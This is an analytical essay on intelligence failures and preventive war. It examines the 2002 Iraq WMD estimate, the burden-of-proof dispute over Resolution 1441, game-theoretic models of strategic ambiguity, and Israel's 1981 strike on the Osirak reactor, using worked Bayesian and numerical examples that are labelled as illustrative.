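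A foreign intelligence service controlled access to Curveball and would not let the Americans question him. The Pentagon's service saw itself as a "conduit" for his reports and left it to analysts to decide whether he was credible. Analysts found his account consistent and technically possible, but they could not check whether he had seen what he described.

In April 2002 another foreign service told the CIA that it was inclined to believe much of Curveball's reporting, but that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators. Satellite images showed a wall across the path that his mobile units supposedly used, but analysts speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to fool the satellites. In the autumn, according to a CIA division chief, an officer of the service handling Curveball called him "crazy" over lunch and worried that he was making things up. The division chief and a colleague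 say they passed these doubts to their superiors. The CIA's director said he was not aware of any concerns about Curveball until well after the main fighting in Iraq had ended, and his deputy said the division chief never told him that Curveball might be a fabricator. The commission found no evidence that the CIA's leaders passed the doubts to Secretary of State Colin Powell, who used Curveball's claims at the United Nations in February 2003.

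The estimate cited multiple sources for the mobile laboratories. Three other people had mentioned them, each in a single report. One later took his story back. Another had come to the Americans through the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group. In May 2002 the Pentagon's intelligence service issued a notice that he was a fabricator, but it never withdrew his report, and within two months analysts were using it again.

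After the war, investigators learned that Curveball had lost his job in 1995, the year he said the secret project began there. He claimed to have witnessed a fatal accident in 1998, when he was not in Iraq. Two trailers that American officials had presented as probable germ laboratories almost certainly made hydrogen. CIA officers finally questioned Curveball in March 2004 and asked him about the wall. He could not explain it, and in May the agency withdrew his reports.

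### Chemical weapons, inferred from trucks

The agencies estimated Iraq's chemical stocks at 100 to 500 tonnes, while admitting in the same sentence that they had "little specific information" about them. They based the lower figure on gaps in the accounts Iraq had given UN inspectors. Those gaps showed that Iraq's records did not add up, but not whether any weapons had survived.

The claim that Iraq had added much of this stock within the past year came mainly from satellite pictures of ammunition depots. Analysts noticed a distinctive kind of tanker truck that had accompanied chemical weapons in the 1980s. They reasoned that the trucks were carrying chemical weapons, that so many trucks meant the weapons were already with the army, and that Iraq must therefore have restarted production. The WMD Commission calls this "layering": each judgment became a foundation for the next, and the doubt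 attached to it disappeared on the way. If each of the three steps had an 80% chance of being right, given the steps before it, the conclusion would have had a chance of about 51%. (These percentages are invented, but the agencies gave no sign of having made such a calculation.)

Analysts also believed that the traffic had increased from March 2002. The United States began photographing Baghdad and the suspected sites much more often that month, and many analysts did not know the extent of the change. The apparent increase in trucks may have come from the extra photographs. Imagery specialists who looked again after the war concluded that one of the most suspicious depots had been used for ordinary maintenance and supply work. The trucks might have been carrying water or fighting fires.

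Reports from human sources gave weak support to the judgment that Iraq had chemical weapons. One informant described a castor oil factory that could be used to make sarin, a nerve gas. The analysts knew that castor beans yield ricin, a different poison, so they took the report to mean that the factory could make both. Some chemical weapons analysts had been coming to think that Iraq had little left, until Curveball's stories about germ weapons changed their minds. They reasoned that if Iraq was hiding germ weapons, it was probably hiding chemical ones too. The two conclusions then seemed to support each other, although much of the confidence in both came from Curveball.

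### What the agencies thought Iraq would do

The agencies were much less sure about Iraq's intent than about its capability. They had low confidence in their judgments about when Saddam Hussein would use weapons of mass destruction, whether he would attack the United States secretly and whether he would share such weapons with al-Qaeda. They thought he was refraining from terrorist attacks on the United States for the moment because he feared giving Washington a stronger reason for war. But they thought he would probably attempt such attacks if he feared that an attack threatening his regime was imminent or unavoidable. By their assessment, an invasion could therefore provoke the attacks it was meant to prevent.

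The Survey Group's findings on intent were less reassuring than its findings on weapons. It concluded that Saddam had never given up the idea of resuming chemical weapons work once economic sanctions ended, and that he remained interested in restarting the nuclear programme. So a forecast that Iraq might want such weapons again had some basis. But that forecast concerned what might happen some years later, under changed conditions, and it would have left more time to consider other responses.

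### The surprise of 1991

In November 1990 the agencies judged that Iraq probably could not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, because they had detected no formal, coordinated programme. After the Gulf War they discovered one, and learned that Iraq had been much closer to a bomb than almost anyone had thought. They had also estimated that Iraq might have made up to 1,000 litres of biological agents. Iraq admitted to 30,165 litres after Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamil, who had run the weapons programmes, defected in 1995.

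These false negatives made analysts fear another one. The National Intelligence Council later observed that in 2002 analysts worried about "a surprise similar to the one in 1991". They started by assuming that Iraq was still hiding weapons. The commission does not fault them for that, because Iraq had lied before and kept obstructing inspectors. Their mistake was to let the assumption harden until they required evidence that Iraq did *not* have weapons, which shifted the burden of proof to Iraq.

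Iraq could hardly have met that burden. Over twelve years the agencies did not produce a single paper on whether Saddam might have destroyed his weapons. Before the war several informants said that he had none, but officers tended to treat such reports as disinformation. One informant explained that Iraq would never admit having no weapons because, in the Middle East, that would be tantamount to suicide. The Survey Group later described a similar dilemma, in which Saddam needed to be free of weapons to get sanctions lifted but wanted his enemies and his own people to think him strong. Probably only six or seven senior officials knew of his decision to halt the programmes. When he told his generals in December 2002 that Iraq had no such weapons, they were surprised, and many still believed that some chemical weapons remained.

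### Why finding nothing changed few minds

Bayes' rule, named after the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes, gives the amount by which new evidence should change a probability. It needs a starting probability, known as the prior, and the chance of seeing the evidence under each explanation. Assume that a search of a country without a weapons programme always finds nothing. Then

P(programme | nothing found) = (prior × miss rate) / (prior × miss rate + 1 − prior)

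where the miss rate is the chance that a search fails to find a programme that exists. All the numbers that follow are illustrative.

Suppose 50 of 100 suspected countries have a secret programme, so the prior is 50%. If searches miss 20% of real programmes, they find nothing in 10 countries that have one and in all 50 that don't. A country where a search finds nothing then has a 17% chance (10 of 60) of having a programme. If analysts instead expect skilful concealment and put the miss rate at 90%, searches find nothing in 45 countries that have a programme and in the same 50 that don't. The chance is then 47% (45 of 95), so the search has barely moved the estimate from 50%.

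Analysts who start out more suspicious are harder still to persuade:

| Prior | After a search that misses 20% | After a search that misses 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 17% | 47% |
| 90% | 64% | 89% |

It is rational to stay at 47% if a search really has a 90% chance of missing hidden weapons, but that figure may not have been fair for Iraq. The failures before 1991 were a good reason to expect spies and satellites to miss things, but inspectors on the ground had done better. In 1991 they confronted Iraq with parts from its enrichment programme, and in 1995 with imports of bacterial growth medium that no civilian industry there could have used. Years of searches in which inspectors with that record found nothing should have counted for more than one satellite photograph that showed nothing. But no inspectors worked in Iraq from the end of 1998 until late 2002, so the old searches became weaker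 evidence of what Iraq might have built since.

A CIA memorandum shows how analysts could go further wrong. It said that years of fruitless searches for the mobile laboratories "indicate they are well hidden". Suppose there is initially a 50% chance that the laboratories exist, split equally between badly hidden ones, which a search misses 20% of the time, and well-hidden ones, which it misses 90% of the time. After an empty search, the chance that *any* laboratories exist falls to about 35%, but the chance that they are well hidden, if they exist, rises from 50% to 82%. The memorandum accounted for the second change but not the first. Under these assumptions, an empty search can make skilful hiding more likely, but it can never make the existence of a programme more likely.

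The same test applies to Iraq's claim that the tubes were for rockets. Iraq would have said this whether or not it was true, so the claim was almost no evidence either way. Both the Army's center and the CIA nevertheless called it a cover story and counted it as part of the case for centrifuges. All agencies agreed that the tubes *could* be used in centrifuges, but this was also weak evidence, since the tubes exactly matched those used in an existing rocket.

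### What the inquiries blamed, and Jervis's reply

The Senate committee reported in July 2004 that most of the estimate's main judgments were either overstated or not supported by the underlying intelligence. It described a shared presumption, or "groupthink", that led analysts to read ambiguous evidence as proof. That month, Lord Butler's review of British intelligence found that the government's public dossier on Iraq had put more weight on the intelligence than it could bear and left out warnings about its limits. The WMD Commission blamed poor collection, careless checking of sources and analysis driven by assumptions. It also found that foreign services shared reports without saying where they came from, so several governments could appear to confirm one another while relying on the same informant.

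Much of the analysts' doubt did not reach their readers. On page 13, after two statements that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, the estimate contained a warning that the agencies knew even less about the programme than they had before the Gulf War. The president's daily briefings had short articles with alarming headlines and little room for doubt. A series of articles on one subject looked like mounting evidence even when all the reporting came from the same source.

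The public received a less cautious account. Three days after the classified estimate, the director of central intelligence published an unclassified version, which *White Paper on Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs*, another chapter of the Senate report, describes as similar in substance but much less detailed. The classified estimate opens with "We judge that Iraq has continued" its programmes, and soon adds that the agencies lack specific information on many key aspects of them. The public version, the CIA's *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002), opens with "Iraq has continued" and omits that admission from the same passage. The commission attributes such changes partly to confusion in the drafting. The White House had asked for a public paper in May, and phrases such as "we assess" were lost when officials tried to match that paper to the classified estimate.

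An official who helped produce the estimate, quoted on the debate website ProCon, still believed after the war that "we were on solid ground" in reaching its judgments. Robert Jervis, a political scientist who studied intelligence failures, was less critical than the inquiries. He argued that the main conclusion, that Iraq had active weapons programmes, was plausible on the evidence, but that the estimate was too certain. In his view, better methods would have produced a more hesitant estimate with much the same conclusion.

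The commission concedes much of this. It calls the suspicion that Iraq had kept a chemical weapons capability the only sensible conclusion, and doubts that even an informant close to Saddam would have settled the matter. But it insists that the agencies "could and should have come much closer" to the truth. The evidence supports Jervis on whether Iraq had kept some old weapons, but it supports the commission on whether Iraq was making new ones. A fair assessment of the tubes would have suggested that they were for rockets, and without the tubes the CIA had no nuclear case that it believed. Without the trucks, the agencies had little reason to say that Iraq had restarted chemical production.

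Whether a more hesitant estimate would have prevented the war depends partly on how probable the threat had to be to justify action. In the previous section's hypothetical war, where that threshold was 40%, lowering the probability of the threat from 90% to 60% would not change the decision, but the same reduction would reverse it if the threshold were 80%. A case for preventive war also had to show more than possession of weapons.

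### The argument over political pressure

The WMD Commission investigated critics' suspicion that the White House had bullied the agencies into finding weapons, and found no analyst who said that political pressure had changed a judgment. The CIA's ombudsman for politicisation reached the same conclusion after confidential interviews. The timing is also evidence against a simple explanation of coercion. Curveball's reports began raising the estimates in early 2000, before President Bush took office, and the CIA formed its view of the tubes in 2001, well before the debate over invasion. Foreign governments that did not want a war also believed that Iraq had weapons, although their judgments were less independent because agencies shared reports.

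Some evidence suggests that the political climate influenced the estimate. The Energy Department analyst who attended the meeting on it denied that anyone had put pressure on his department, but admitted that the department "didn't want to come out before the war" and say that Iraq was not rebuilding its nuclear programme. A former senior intelligence officer said that Energy's position "made sense politically but not substantively". The national intelligence officer for the Middle East described strong official interest in Iraqi weapons and a growing conviction that war was inevitable, though he denied that this had dictated the conclusions. The ombudsman thought that analysts working on Iraq had faced more pressure to produce reports quickly for such senior readers than any others in the CIA's history. Analysts leaned towards the worst case because American troops were about to face whatever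 weapons Iraq had, but they did not say so in the estimate.

The analysts' denials of pressure are some evidence, but people often don't notice how a prevailing view influences them. An analyst who shares that view may ask fewer questions about an informant who confirms it, without anyone telling him to. Some working-level CIA analysts said their managers rewarded judgments that fitted the consensus and discouraged others. After the war, two who pressed for corrections, one about Curveball and one about chemical weapons, said they had been made to leave their unit. The commission regarded this as bad management, and found such complaints no more common in that unit than among CIA analysts generally. In a 2004 survey, 17% of the unit's analysts and 23% of all CIA analysts reported that some managers made it hard to publish opposing views.

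The commission had no authority to investigate how policymakers used the intelligence they received, as it acknowledged in a sentence reproduced in SourceWatch's *Commission on the Intelligence Capabilities of the United States*. It could clear officials of ordering a false estimate, but could not say whether they had exaggerated the estimate to the public. The Carnegie Endowment's *You Can't Handle the Truth* (2005) objected that this limit also undermined the commission's advice that policymakers push the agencies harder. Nobody could tell whether that advice was wise, it argued, without knowing whether the White House had already pushed them too hard.

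## Iraq 2003: asking the accused state to prove its innocence

The Bush administration's case against Iraq to Congress and the public depended on what the intelligence agencies could support. At the United Nations, it also had an argument that did not strictly need an intelligence estimate. The Security Council had ordered Iraq in 1991 to disarm and to let inspectors confirm that it had. Under this argument, Iraq was at fault if it could not show that it had obeyed, whether or not anyone found a weapon.

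### The duties Iraq accepted in 1991

In April 1991 the UN Security Council set out the ceasefire terms for the Gulf War in Resolution 687. Iraq had to declare its chemical and biological weapons, longer-range missiles and nuclear materials, and let international inspectors destroy or remove them. Most governments do not have to account for their arsenals to anyone, but Iraq did because it had invaded Kuwait and lost.

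Within months Iraq ruined its chances of proving that it had complied. It hid part of its stocks and then, in the summer of 1991, destroyed much of what it had hidden without inspectors present. When it later admitted this, inspectors could confirm that some of the weapons had been destroyed but could not reliably count them.

For a decade no government treated this gap in the records as sufficient grounds for an invasion. Stern and Wiener note that in the 1990s the United States and the Council still had to find evidence of weapons before taking further measures. Iraq had the burden of proving that it had disarmed, and a state that wanted to attack Iraq had the separate burden of justifying the attack, as the traditional law of self-defence requires. In 2002 and 2003 American and British officials increasingly argued as if Iraq's failure to prove its disarmament was enough to justify an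 attack.

### Resolution 1441 and the burden of proof

On 8 November 2002 all fifteen members of the UN Security Council voted for *Resolution 1441*. It held Iraq in "material breach" of its obligations, meaning a violation serious enough to put the ceasefire in question. It also gave Iraq "a final opportunity to comply". Iraq had 30 days to submit a full declaration of its weapons programmes, and inspectors were to return with wider powers.

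Council members disagreed about what would follow if Iraq did not comply. According to the Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Resolution 1441*, France and Russia thought the first American and British draft set too low a threshold for military action. The compromise required reports of Iraqi non-compliance to come back to the Council.

The compromise also left the burden of proof unclear. Under the resolution, false statements or omissions in Iraq's declaration, together with a failure to cooperate, would be a further material breach. But if Iraq had no weapons, a declaration listing none was complete, so an accuser could prove an omission only by showing that weapons existed.

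Iraq delivered a declaration of about 12,000 pages on 7 December. Its central claim, that Iraq had no banned weapons, was true, but Hans Blix, who led the UN inspectors for chemical and biological weapons and missiles, found little new in the document and few answers to the old questions.

In December 2002, without waiting for the inspectors' findings, the White House press secretary, Ari Fleischer, said that "the burden of proof lies with Saddam Hussein". Madeleine Albright, secretary of state under President Clinton, agreed that there was "no question" that it lay on Iraq. Stern and Wiener, who collected these remarks, see the same shift in Secretary of State Colin Powell's speech to the Council on 5 February 2003, in which he argued that Iraq had to disarm openly and that the inspectors were not detectives. Canada's foreign minister, Bill Graham, said the speech amounted to "a transfer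 of the burden of proof" from the United States to Saddam.

But Powell spent most of the speech trying to prove that Iraq had weapons. He showed satellite photographs, described the mobile laboratories and played intercepted conversations between Iraqi officers. Adding this evidence to the argument about Iraq's unmet duties was risky, because listeners could then reasonably judge the case for war by the quality of the evidence. If he had relied only on the unmet duties, errors in the intelligence would have mattered less.

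### What the inspectors reported

Blix told the Council in late January that Iraq was opening its sites to inspectors but had not genuinely accepted disarmament. He cited, among other examples, an Iraqi air force document indicating that Iraq had used about 6,500 fewer chemical bombs in its war with Iran than it had declared. Those bombs would have held around 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent. In February he warned the Council not to jump to the conclusion that they existed, but said that if they did not, Iraq should produce credible evidence of that.

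Blix therefore kept the burden of accounting for the bombs on Iraq but did not treat a gap in the account as proof of guilt. He later complained that for the Bush administration "'unaccounted for' equaled 'existing'". Armies at war keep poor records, and failing to record 6,500 bombs that the air force had dropped would have left the same gap as hiding them.

Mohamed ElBaradei, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), was closer to a conclusion on nuclear weapons. On 7 March he told the UN Security Council that three months of inspections had found no evidence or plausible sign that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. He thought the aluminium tubes were unlikely to be for centrifuges, and he reported that the documents on uranium from Africa were not authentic. The strongest evidence for the most frightening claim about Iraq had therefore been publicly discredited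 about two weeks before the invasion.

The United States and Britain were then seeking a second resolution. The text that CBS News published was based on Iraq's record of non-compliance and contained no finding that Iraq possessed any particular weapon. Under an amended draft of 7 March, Iraq would have failed to take its final opportunity unless the Council concluded by 17 March that it was cooperating fully. Any permanent member can veto a Council decision, so either Washington or London could have blocked a finding in Iraq's favour, and the lack of a decision would have counted against Iraq. The existing arrangement favoured Iraq instead, because France or Russia could have blocked a finding against it.

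The sponsors could not win enough support and withdrew the draft. France, Germany and Russia were content to let the inspections continue (Payne 2005, *Deliberating Preventive War*). The invasion began on 20 March without a new vote.

### The case for making Iraq prove it

Mario Loyola, a former consultant in the Pentagon's policy office, defends placing the burden of proof on Iraq in National Review's *The Uncertainty Dilemma* (2007). He argues that intelligence is by nature fragmentary and that the evidence that could have settled the matter was under Saddam's control. Saddam had lied before, and after the 11 September attacks, wrongly trusting him might have done harm that no later punishment could repair. On this view, only transparency could have removed the threat, and Iraq's failure to provide it justified war even if the CIA's reports were worthless.

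Loyola compares Iraq to a company that sells shares to the public. American securities laws require such a company to publish audited accounts. If it doesn't file them, regulators can penalise it without first proving fraud. The rule is sensible because the company has information that outsiders lack.

The same reasoning leads Loyola to criticise the administration. He thinks that Resolution 1441 in practice put the burden of proof on the United States, and that Powell then presented inferences as hard evidence. If officials believed that uncertainty was enough to justify war, he argues, they should have said plainly that an inconclusive inspection would lead to it. He concedes that saying so might have reduced public support. This is a serious concession, because the public may have backed the war for a different reason from the one he thinks justified it.

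The comparison with company law supports a duty to disclose better than it supports an invasion. A company that misses a filing faces a fine or loses its listing, and a court can review the penalty. Iraq had already spent twelve years under economic sanctions for failing to satisfy the Council. The invasion was a far heavier penalty, and it fell largely on Iraqis who had no say over what their government disclosed. It may be reasonable to presume the worst when the response is an inspection or a trade restriction, but not when it is a war.

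### Why the proof was so hard to give

A state can sometimes show that it has no banned weapons, although people often say that nobody can prove a negative. South Africa built six nuclear bombs, dismantled them and announced this in 1993. IAEA inspectors checked its production records against its remaining uranium and concluded that the programme was over. A state can make its innocence credible if it kept good records, if the material is hard to make and easy to measure, and if its officials can speak freely.

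Iraq had none of these advantages on chemical and biological weapons. It had destroyed stocks without witnesses, germ cultures can be regrown from a tiny sample, and its scientists feared the regime. Soil tests where Iraq said it had poured away anthrax might show that some had been there, but inspectors doubted that the tests could establish how much.

Stern and Wiener describe the resulting trap. If Saddam had produced some forbidden material, the Americans would have suspected he was hiding more. When he said he had none, US officials called it stonewalling. When inspectors found nothing, US agencies were not persuaded. An accused state can meet a burden of proof only if its accuser can name evidence that would be enough, and Washington never clearly named any.

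Testimony could not easily help either. Levi points out that an Iraqi who denied that the country had weapons ran no special risk from the regime, whether or not he was lying, so his denial was weak evidence. An informant inside Iraq who accused the regime risked his life, which was a reason to believe him. Levi makes an exception for people connected with the exile politician Ahmed Chalabi, who stood to gain from an invasion. The exception needs to be wider, since Curveball, the source for the claim about mobile laboratories, was already safe abroad when he told his story.

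### Why an innocent state may prefer doubt

Saddam also had reasons for not wanting everyone to know the truth. Iraq had fought Iran from 1980 to 1988 and used chemical weapons to stop Iranian offensives. In 2004 he told George Piro, the FBI agent who questioned him in prison, that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weakness than about the US reaction to his keeping inspectors out. Woods, Lacey and Williamson, who studied captured Iraqi documents and interviews with officials for the US military, report that Saddam told his inner circle that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction. When someone suggested removing all doubt, he refused because he thought it would encourage his enemies to attack.

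By late 2002 Saddam Hussein feared the Americans more and wanted to satisfy the inspectors. His officials ordered units to search their bases and clear out anything left over from the old programmes. The clear-out looked like concealment. In one conversation that Powell played to the Council, an officer tells another to remove the words "nerve agents" from wireless instructions. Woods and his colleagues think this order was part of the effort to comply. American analysts had heard similar orders during years of real deception and had no way of knowing that the purpose had changed.

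The evidence for deliberate ambiguity has weaknesses, because Saddam was a prisoner who may have wanted to appear a shrewd strategist and his former officials had reputations to protect. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a political scientist who has worked with Iraqi records, gives more weight to disorder inside the regime. Officials who had lied to inspectors in the 1990s could not later tell the full truth without exposing those lies, and Saddam did not fully control what his subordinates disclosed. The two explanations are compatible, and both could account for why Iraq behaved as if it had weapons when it did not.

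### Baliga and Sjöström: doubt as a substitute for weapons

In *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, Baliga and Sjöström (2008) use a game between a big power and a small one to work out when such ambiguity makes sense. The small power starts without advanced weapons and can pay for a programme that may or may not succeed. It then decides whether to admit inspectors, who cost little and never make mistakes. Unless inspectors go in, the big power cannot see whether the small one tried to arm or whether it succeeded. The big power then decides whether to attack.

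Each leader also has a private character. The big power's leader may be a dove, who never wants to attack, a hawk, who always does, or an opportunist, who wants to attack an unarmed country but is usually deterred by an armed one. The small power's leader is probably "normal", but there is a small chance that he is "crazy", which in the model means that he might, for example, share his weapons with terrorists. Inspections can reveal whether he has weapons but not whether he is crazy.

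If inspections always reveal the truth, an unarmed country has only the doves' restraint to protect it, so both kinds of small-power leader try to arm. If the small power always refuses inspections, its weapons cannot deter anyone because nobody sees them. They are useful only for fighting back, so a normal leader has less reason to buy them.

The following example illustrates the effect with invented numbers that satisfy the model's assumptions. Suppose that a weapons programme succeeds half the time and that 10% of small-power leaders are crazy. The big power's leader gains between −5 and 10 from attacking an unarmed country, with every value equally likely, and 10 less if the country is armed. If he leaves an armed country alone, he loses 1 if its leader is normal and 20 if its leader is crazy. The small power loses 12 if it is attacked while unarmed, 2 if it is attacked while armed, and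 2.5 from running a programme.

| | Inspections reveal everything | No inspections |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the small power tries to arm | 100% | 77% |
| Chance that it ends up armed | 50% | 38% |
| Chance of attack if it is armed | 19% | 50% |
| Chance of attack if it is unarmed | 67% | 50% |

With inspections, successful arming cuts the risk of attack from 67% to 19%. Without them, the risk is 50% whether or not arming succeeds. Ambiguity therefore reduces the spread of weapons. This is the paper's main result, and it contradicts the usual view that inspections always make the world safer. But ambiguity does not necessarily reduce war, and in this example it raises the overall chance of attack from 43% to 50%, because some opportunists attack a country that turns out to be armed.

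An armed country also refuses inspections in this second case, because revealing its weapons would lead the big power to suspect that its leader was crazy. Since armed and unarmed countries both refuse, refusing does not show whether a country is armed. This bears on Levi's question of whether obstruction should count as a sign of guilt. If a state benefits from doubt about its weapons whether or not it has any, obstruction is weak evidence.

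In Baliga and Sjöström's model, the big power's leader can also send a message before the small power decides whether to arm. Under some conditions, middling opportunists demand inspections because they would act on the results. Doves and hawks have already made up their minds and only want to discourage arming, so both send a soothing message. That message reassures the small power only if hawks are rare.

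The model fits Saddam's fear of Iran well but his conflict with Washington poorly. In the model, the harmful mistake is attacking an armed country, but the United States mistakenly attacked an unarmed one. The model's opportunist welcomes news that his target has no weapons, whereas President Bush said that his aim was disarmament. If Bush meant it, full disclosure would have protected Iraq. If Saddam thought that the United States would attack anyway, he had little reason to disclose anything. The model also leaves out allies and voters, so it cannot explain why a hawk might demand inspections to win their support.

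It also has only one big power. Hummel (2015), in *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries*, adds a second adversary. One rival would attack if the country were weak, the other if it were building up its strength. Hummel finds that ambiguity can still be the country's best choice, depending on how hawkish the rivals are and how accurate their intelligence is. In Iraq's case, Iran roughly fits the first role and the United States the second.

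### Debs and Monteiro: attacking without conclusive evidence

Baliga and Sjöström's model mainly explains the behaviour of the accused state. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, explain why the accuser might attack an innocent state. They start from the familiar idea that a state may fight now because a rival is growing stronger, and observe that most large, rapid shifts in power come from decisions to invest in arms. If the state can see its rival's decision, it can threaten to attack, which deters the investment and avoids war. If the rival can hide the decision, it may hope to present its new weapons as an accomplished fact. Knowing this, the state may attack without conclusive evidence.

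A simplified version of their model, without the bargaining, shows the steps. The suspect decides whether to arm in secret. It loses 2 by arming, gains 12 if it arms and nobody attacks, and loses 20 if it is attacked. The other state, the watcher, detects a quarter of secret programmes and never sees false evidence. It loses 3 by attacking and 9 if the suspect arms successfully, and an attack always stops a programme. The watcher attacks when it sees evidence. When it sees none, attacking is worthwhile if the chance of a hidden programme is above 3/9, or one in three.

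The watcher cannot settle on a fixed rule for cases without evidence. If it never attacked in those cases, arming would pay, so the suspect would always arm and the watcher should then attack. If it always attacked, the suspect would gain nothing by arming, and the attacks would be pointless. The two sides are in balance when the suspect arms 40% of the time and the watcher, seeing nothing, attacks half the time. In 100 such encounters:

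| | Evidence found, attack | No evidence, attack | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arming (40) | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| Not arming (60) | 0 | 30 | 30 |

The watcher attacks 45 times without evidence, and 30 of those attacks hit a state that was not arming. Each attack is still rational given what it knew, because the chance of a hidden programme was exactly at the watcher's threshold for attacking.

Debs and Monteiro find that more effective preventive wars are more likely to hit states that are not arming. In the example, if the watcher loses 1 instead of 3 by attacking, its threshold for attacking falls to one in nine. The suspect expects the watcher to act on weaker suspicion, so it arms only 14% of the time, and about 43 of every 100 encounters end in an attack on an innocent state. A strong military power that expects an easy victory is therefore especially prone to this error.

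Debs and Monteiro apply their theory to the invasion of Iraq. It explains how a government could go to war on weak evidence without being stupid or dishonest, but it does not show that this is what happened. In the model, the watcher knows how often it misses programmes, weighs the evidence correctly and knows what a war will cost. In 2002, the US agencies misjudged the evidence, and forecasts of the war's cost were far too low. The simplified version also gives the watcher only one chance to look, whereas in March 2003 inspectors were in Iraq and finding out more every week. They were learning most about the nuclear danger, and an Iraqi nuclear weapon would have caused the biggest shift in power.

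### What inspections could have settled by summer 2003

On 7 March Blix estimated that the remaining disarmament tasks would take months, rather than weeks or years. If the Council had given the inspectors until the end of the summer and Iraq had given them full access, they could have tested most of the specific accusations. ElBaradei had already dealt with the tubes and the African documents, and a large centrifuge plant would have been hard to hide from inspectors on the ground. They could have visited the depots where analysts had seen suspicious trucks and the building that Curveball described. Inspections were already working on missiles, where the US estimate was correct. On 1 March Iraq began destroying its Al Samoud 2 missiles under UN supervision because they exceeded the permitted range.

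Inspectors could not have proved that Iraq had no chemical shell or vial of germs left. In the earlier example, an analyst who began 90% sure was still 64% sure after an empty search of the kind that misses 20% of what exists. A second empty search should lower the figure to 26%, and a third to 7%, if a stock missed once is no more likely to be missed again. But if a tenth of possible stocks are too well hidden for any search to find, the figure can never fall below 47%. Whether more searches would have persuaded a sceptic therefore depended on how well he thought Iraq could hide weapons, and years of Iraqi deception had given him reason to think it could hide them very well.

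Even during the occupation, when American teams could move freely around the country and had its scientists in custody, the search for banned weapons took a long time. Washington did not officially end it until January 2005, according to Stern and Wiener. No inspection could have established what Saddam would want in five years, or whether he would keep cooperating after the army that had frightened him into it left.

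Waiting could still have been useful despite these limits. In an October 2002 speech that Payne quotes, Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, set a demanding test for what the administration called preemptive action: "the risks of waiting must far outweigh the risks of action". The agencies thought that Iraq would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade. A few more months would have given the IAEA time to finish its nuclear checks and, even if the agencies were right, would have brought Iraq little closer to a weapon. Waiting did carry risks, because the troops in Kuwait could not stay ready indefinitely and Iraq might have stopped cooperating if they left. But Rice's test required the administration to show that those risks far outweighed the risks of war, and Iraq's failure to account for its old bombs could not show that.

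## Osirak 1981 and Syria 2007: strikes on single reactors

When Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, its leaders knew where the target was, and the doubt was about what Iraq and Syria meant to do with the reactors. Before the invasion of Iraq, by contrast, nobody could show where the banned weapons were. Both Israeli raids destroyed their targets and neither started a war, so advocates of preventive force often cite them as successes.

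A running reactor turns some of the uranium in its fuel into plutonium, which can be used in a bomb. To make a bomb, the owner must then extract the plutonium chemically, a step called reprocessing, and build the explosive device. A reactor is therefore evidence of one step towards a bomb, and the strength of that evidence depends on the reactor's design.

### What Israel feared at Osirak

According to Reiter's *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (2005), Iraq began to consider nuclear weapons as early as 1971, partly from fear of Israel's. It then asked France for a type of reactor that could have made enough plutonium for five to eight bombs a year. France refused, but in 1975 agreed to sell a research reactor much worse at making plutonium. That September Saddam Hussein, then vice president, publicly called the purchase "the first actual step in the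 production of an Arab atomic weapon".

Israel first tried sabotage. In April 1979 its agents set off explosions at a French plant near Toulouse and damaged the reactor's core before delivery. On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli F-16s destroyed the reactor in less than two minutes. Israel called the raid self-defence and argued that it had to strike before the reactor started up, because bombing a running reactor could cause a meltdown, as Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* recounts.

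Israel had good evidence that Saddam wanted nuclear weapons, but weaker evidence that the Osirak reactor could supply the plutonium for them. Estimates of the reactor's yearly plutonium output varied by a factor of eight. The right-hand column shows how long the reactor would take at each rate to produce 5 kg, the amount that the most sophisticated bomb designs need. Iraq would probably have needed more than 5 kg.

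| Source of the estimate | Plutonium a year | Time to make 5 kg |
|---|---|---|
| CIA | 1 kg | 5 years |
| Iraqi scientists | 2 kg | 2½ years |
| France | 4 kg | 15 months |
| Israel | 8 kg | 7 to 8 months |

The CIA thought that Iraq could raise the reactor's plutonium output to 10 kg by surrounding the core with a blanket of uranium, but that the French or the IAEA would probably notice. French technicians worked at the site all the time, and IAEA inspectors were due to visit every two to four weeks. Making enough plutonium for one bomb would have meant moving highly radioactive rods in and out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times. It would also have used extra fuel, which France supplied and could have stopped sending. Reiter concludes that Iraq would probably have been caught and cut off.

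Roger Richter, a former IAEA official, argued after the raid that Iraq could have evaded these checks. It had kept inspectors out for several months in 1980, after an Iranian air raid, and a wartime blackout could blind the cameras. Reiter answers that some French technicians stayed on in 1980 and that the IAEA later accounted for all the fuel. But Iraq had agreed to admit the technicians, who were the best safeguard, only until 1989.

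The UN Security Council's voting record shows that all fifteen members, including the United States and France, voted to condemn the raid. In *Resolution 487* (1981), they called it a "clear violation" of the UN Charter and said Iraq was entitled to redress. They also asked Israel, which had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), to open its own nuclear facilities to the IAEA.

The Council relied on the IAEA's testimony that safeguards in Iraq had worked satisfactorily "to date". This was weak evidence about the reactor, which had never run and so could not yet have been misused. But Iraq had accepted the inspections the treaty required, and no inspector had caught it cheating. In effect, the Council left the burden of proof on the attacker and did not accept a forecast of future cheating as proof.

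### Did the raid delay an Iraqi bomb?

Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, estimated in 2002 that the Osirak raid had set Iraq back by as much as 15 years. Dick Cheney, then US defense secretary, thanked the pilots in 1991 for making the Gulf War easier. Kenneth Pollack, a former National Security Council official, argued that even a modest delay was decisive because it kept Iraq from having a bomb by 1991, after which sanctions and inspections ended the programme for good.

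Iraq expanded its nuclear programme after the strike, which complicates this account. In September 1981 Saddam brought back Jafar Dhia Jafar, a leading nuclear physicist he had imprisoned in 1979, and told him that Iraq needed a weapon to deter Israel. By Reiter's figures, the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Jafar persuaded Saddam to stay in the NPT and "keep them guessing". IAEA inspectors could confirm that the reactor was in ruins while the new work went on elsewhere.

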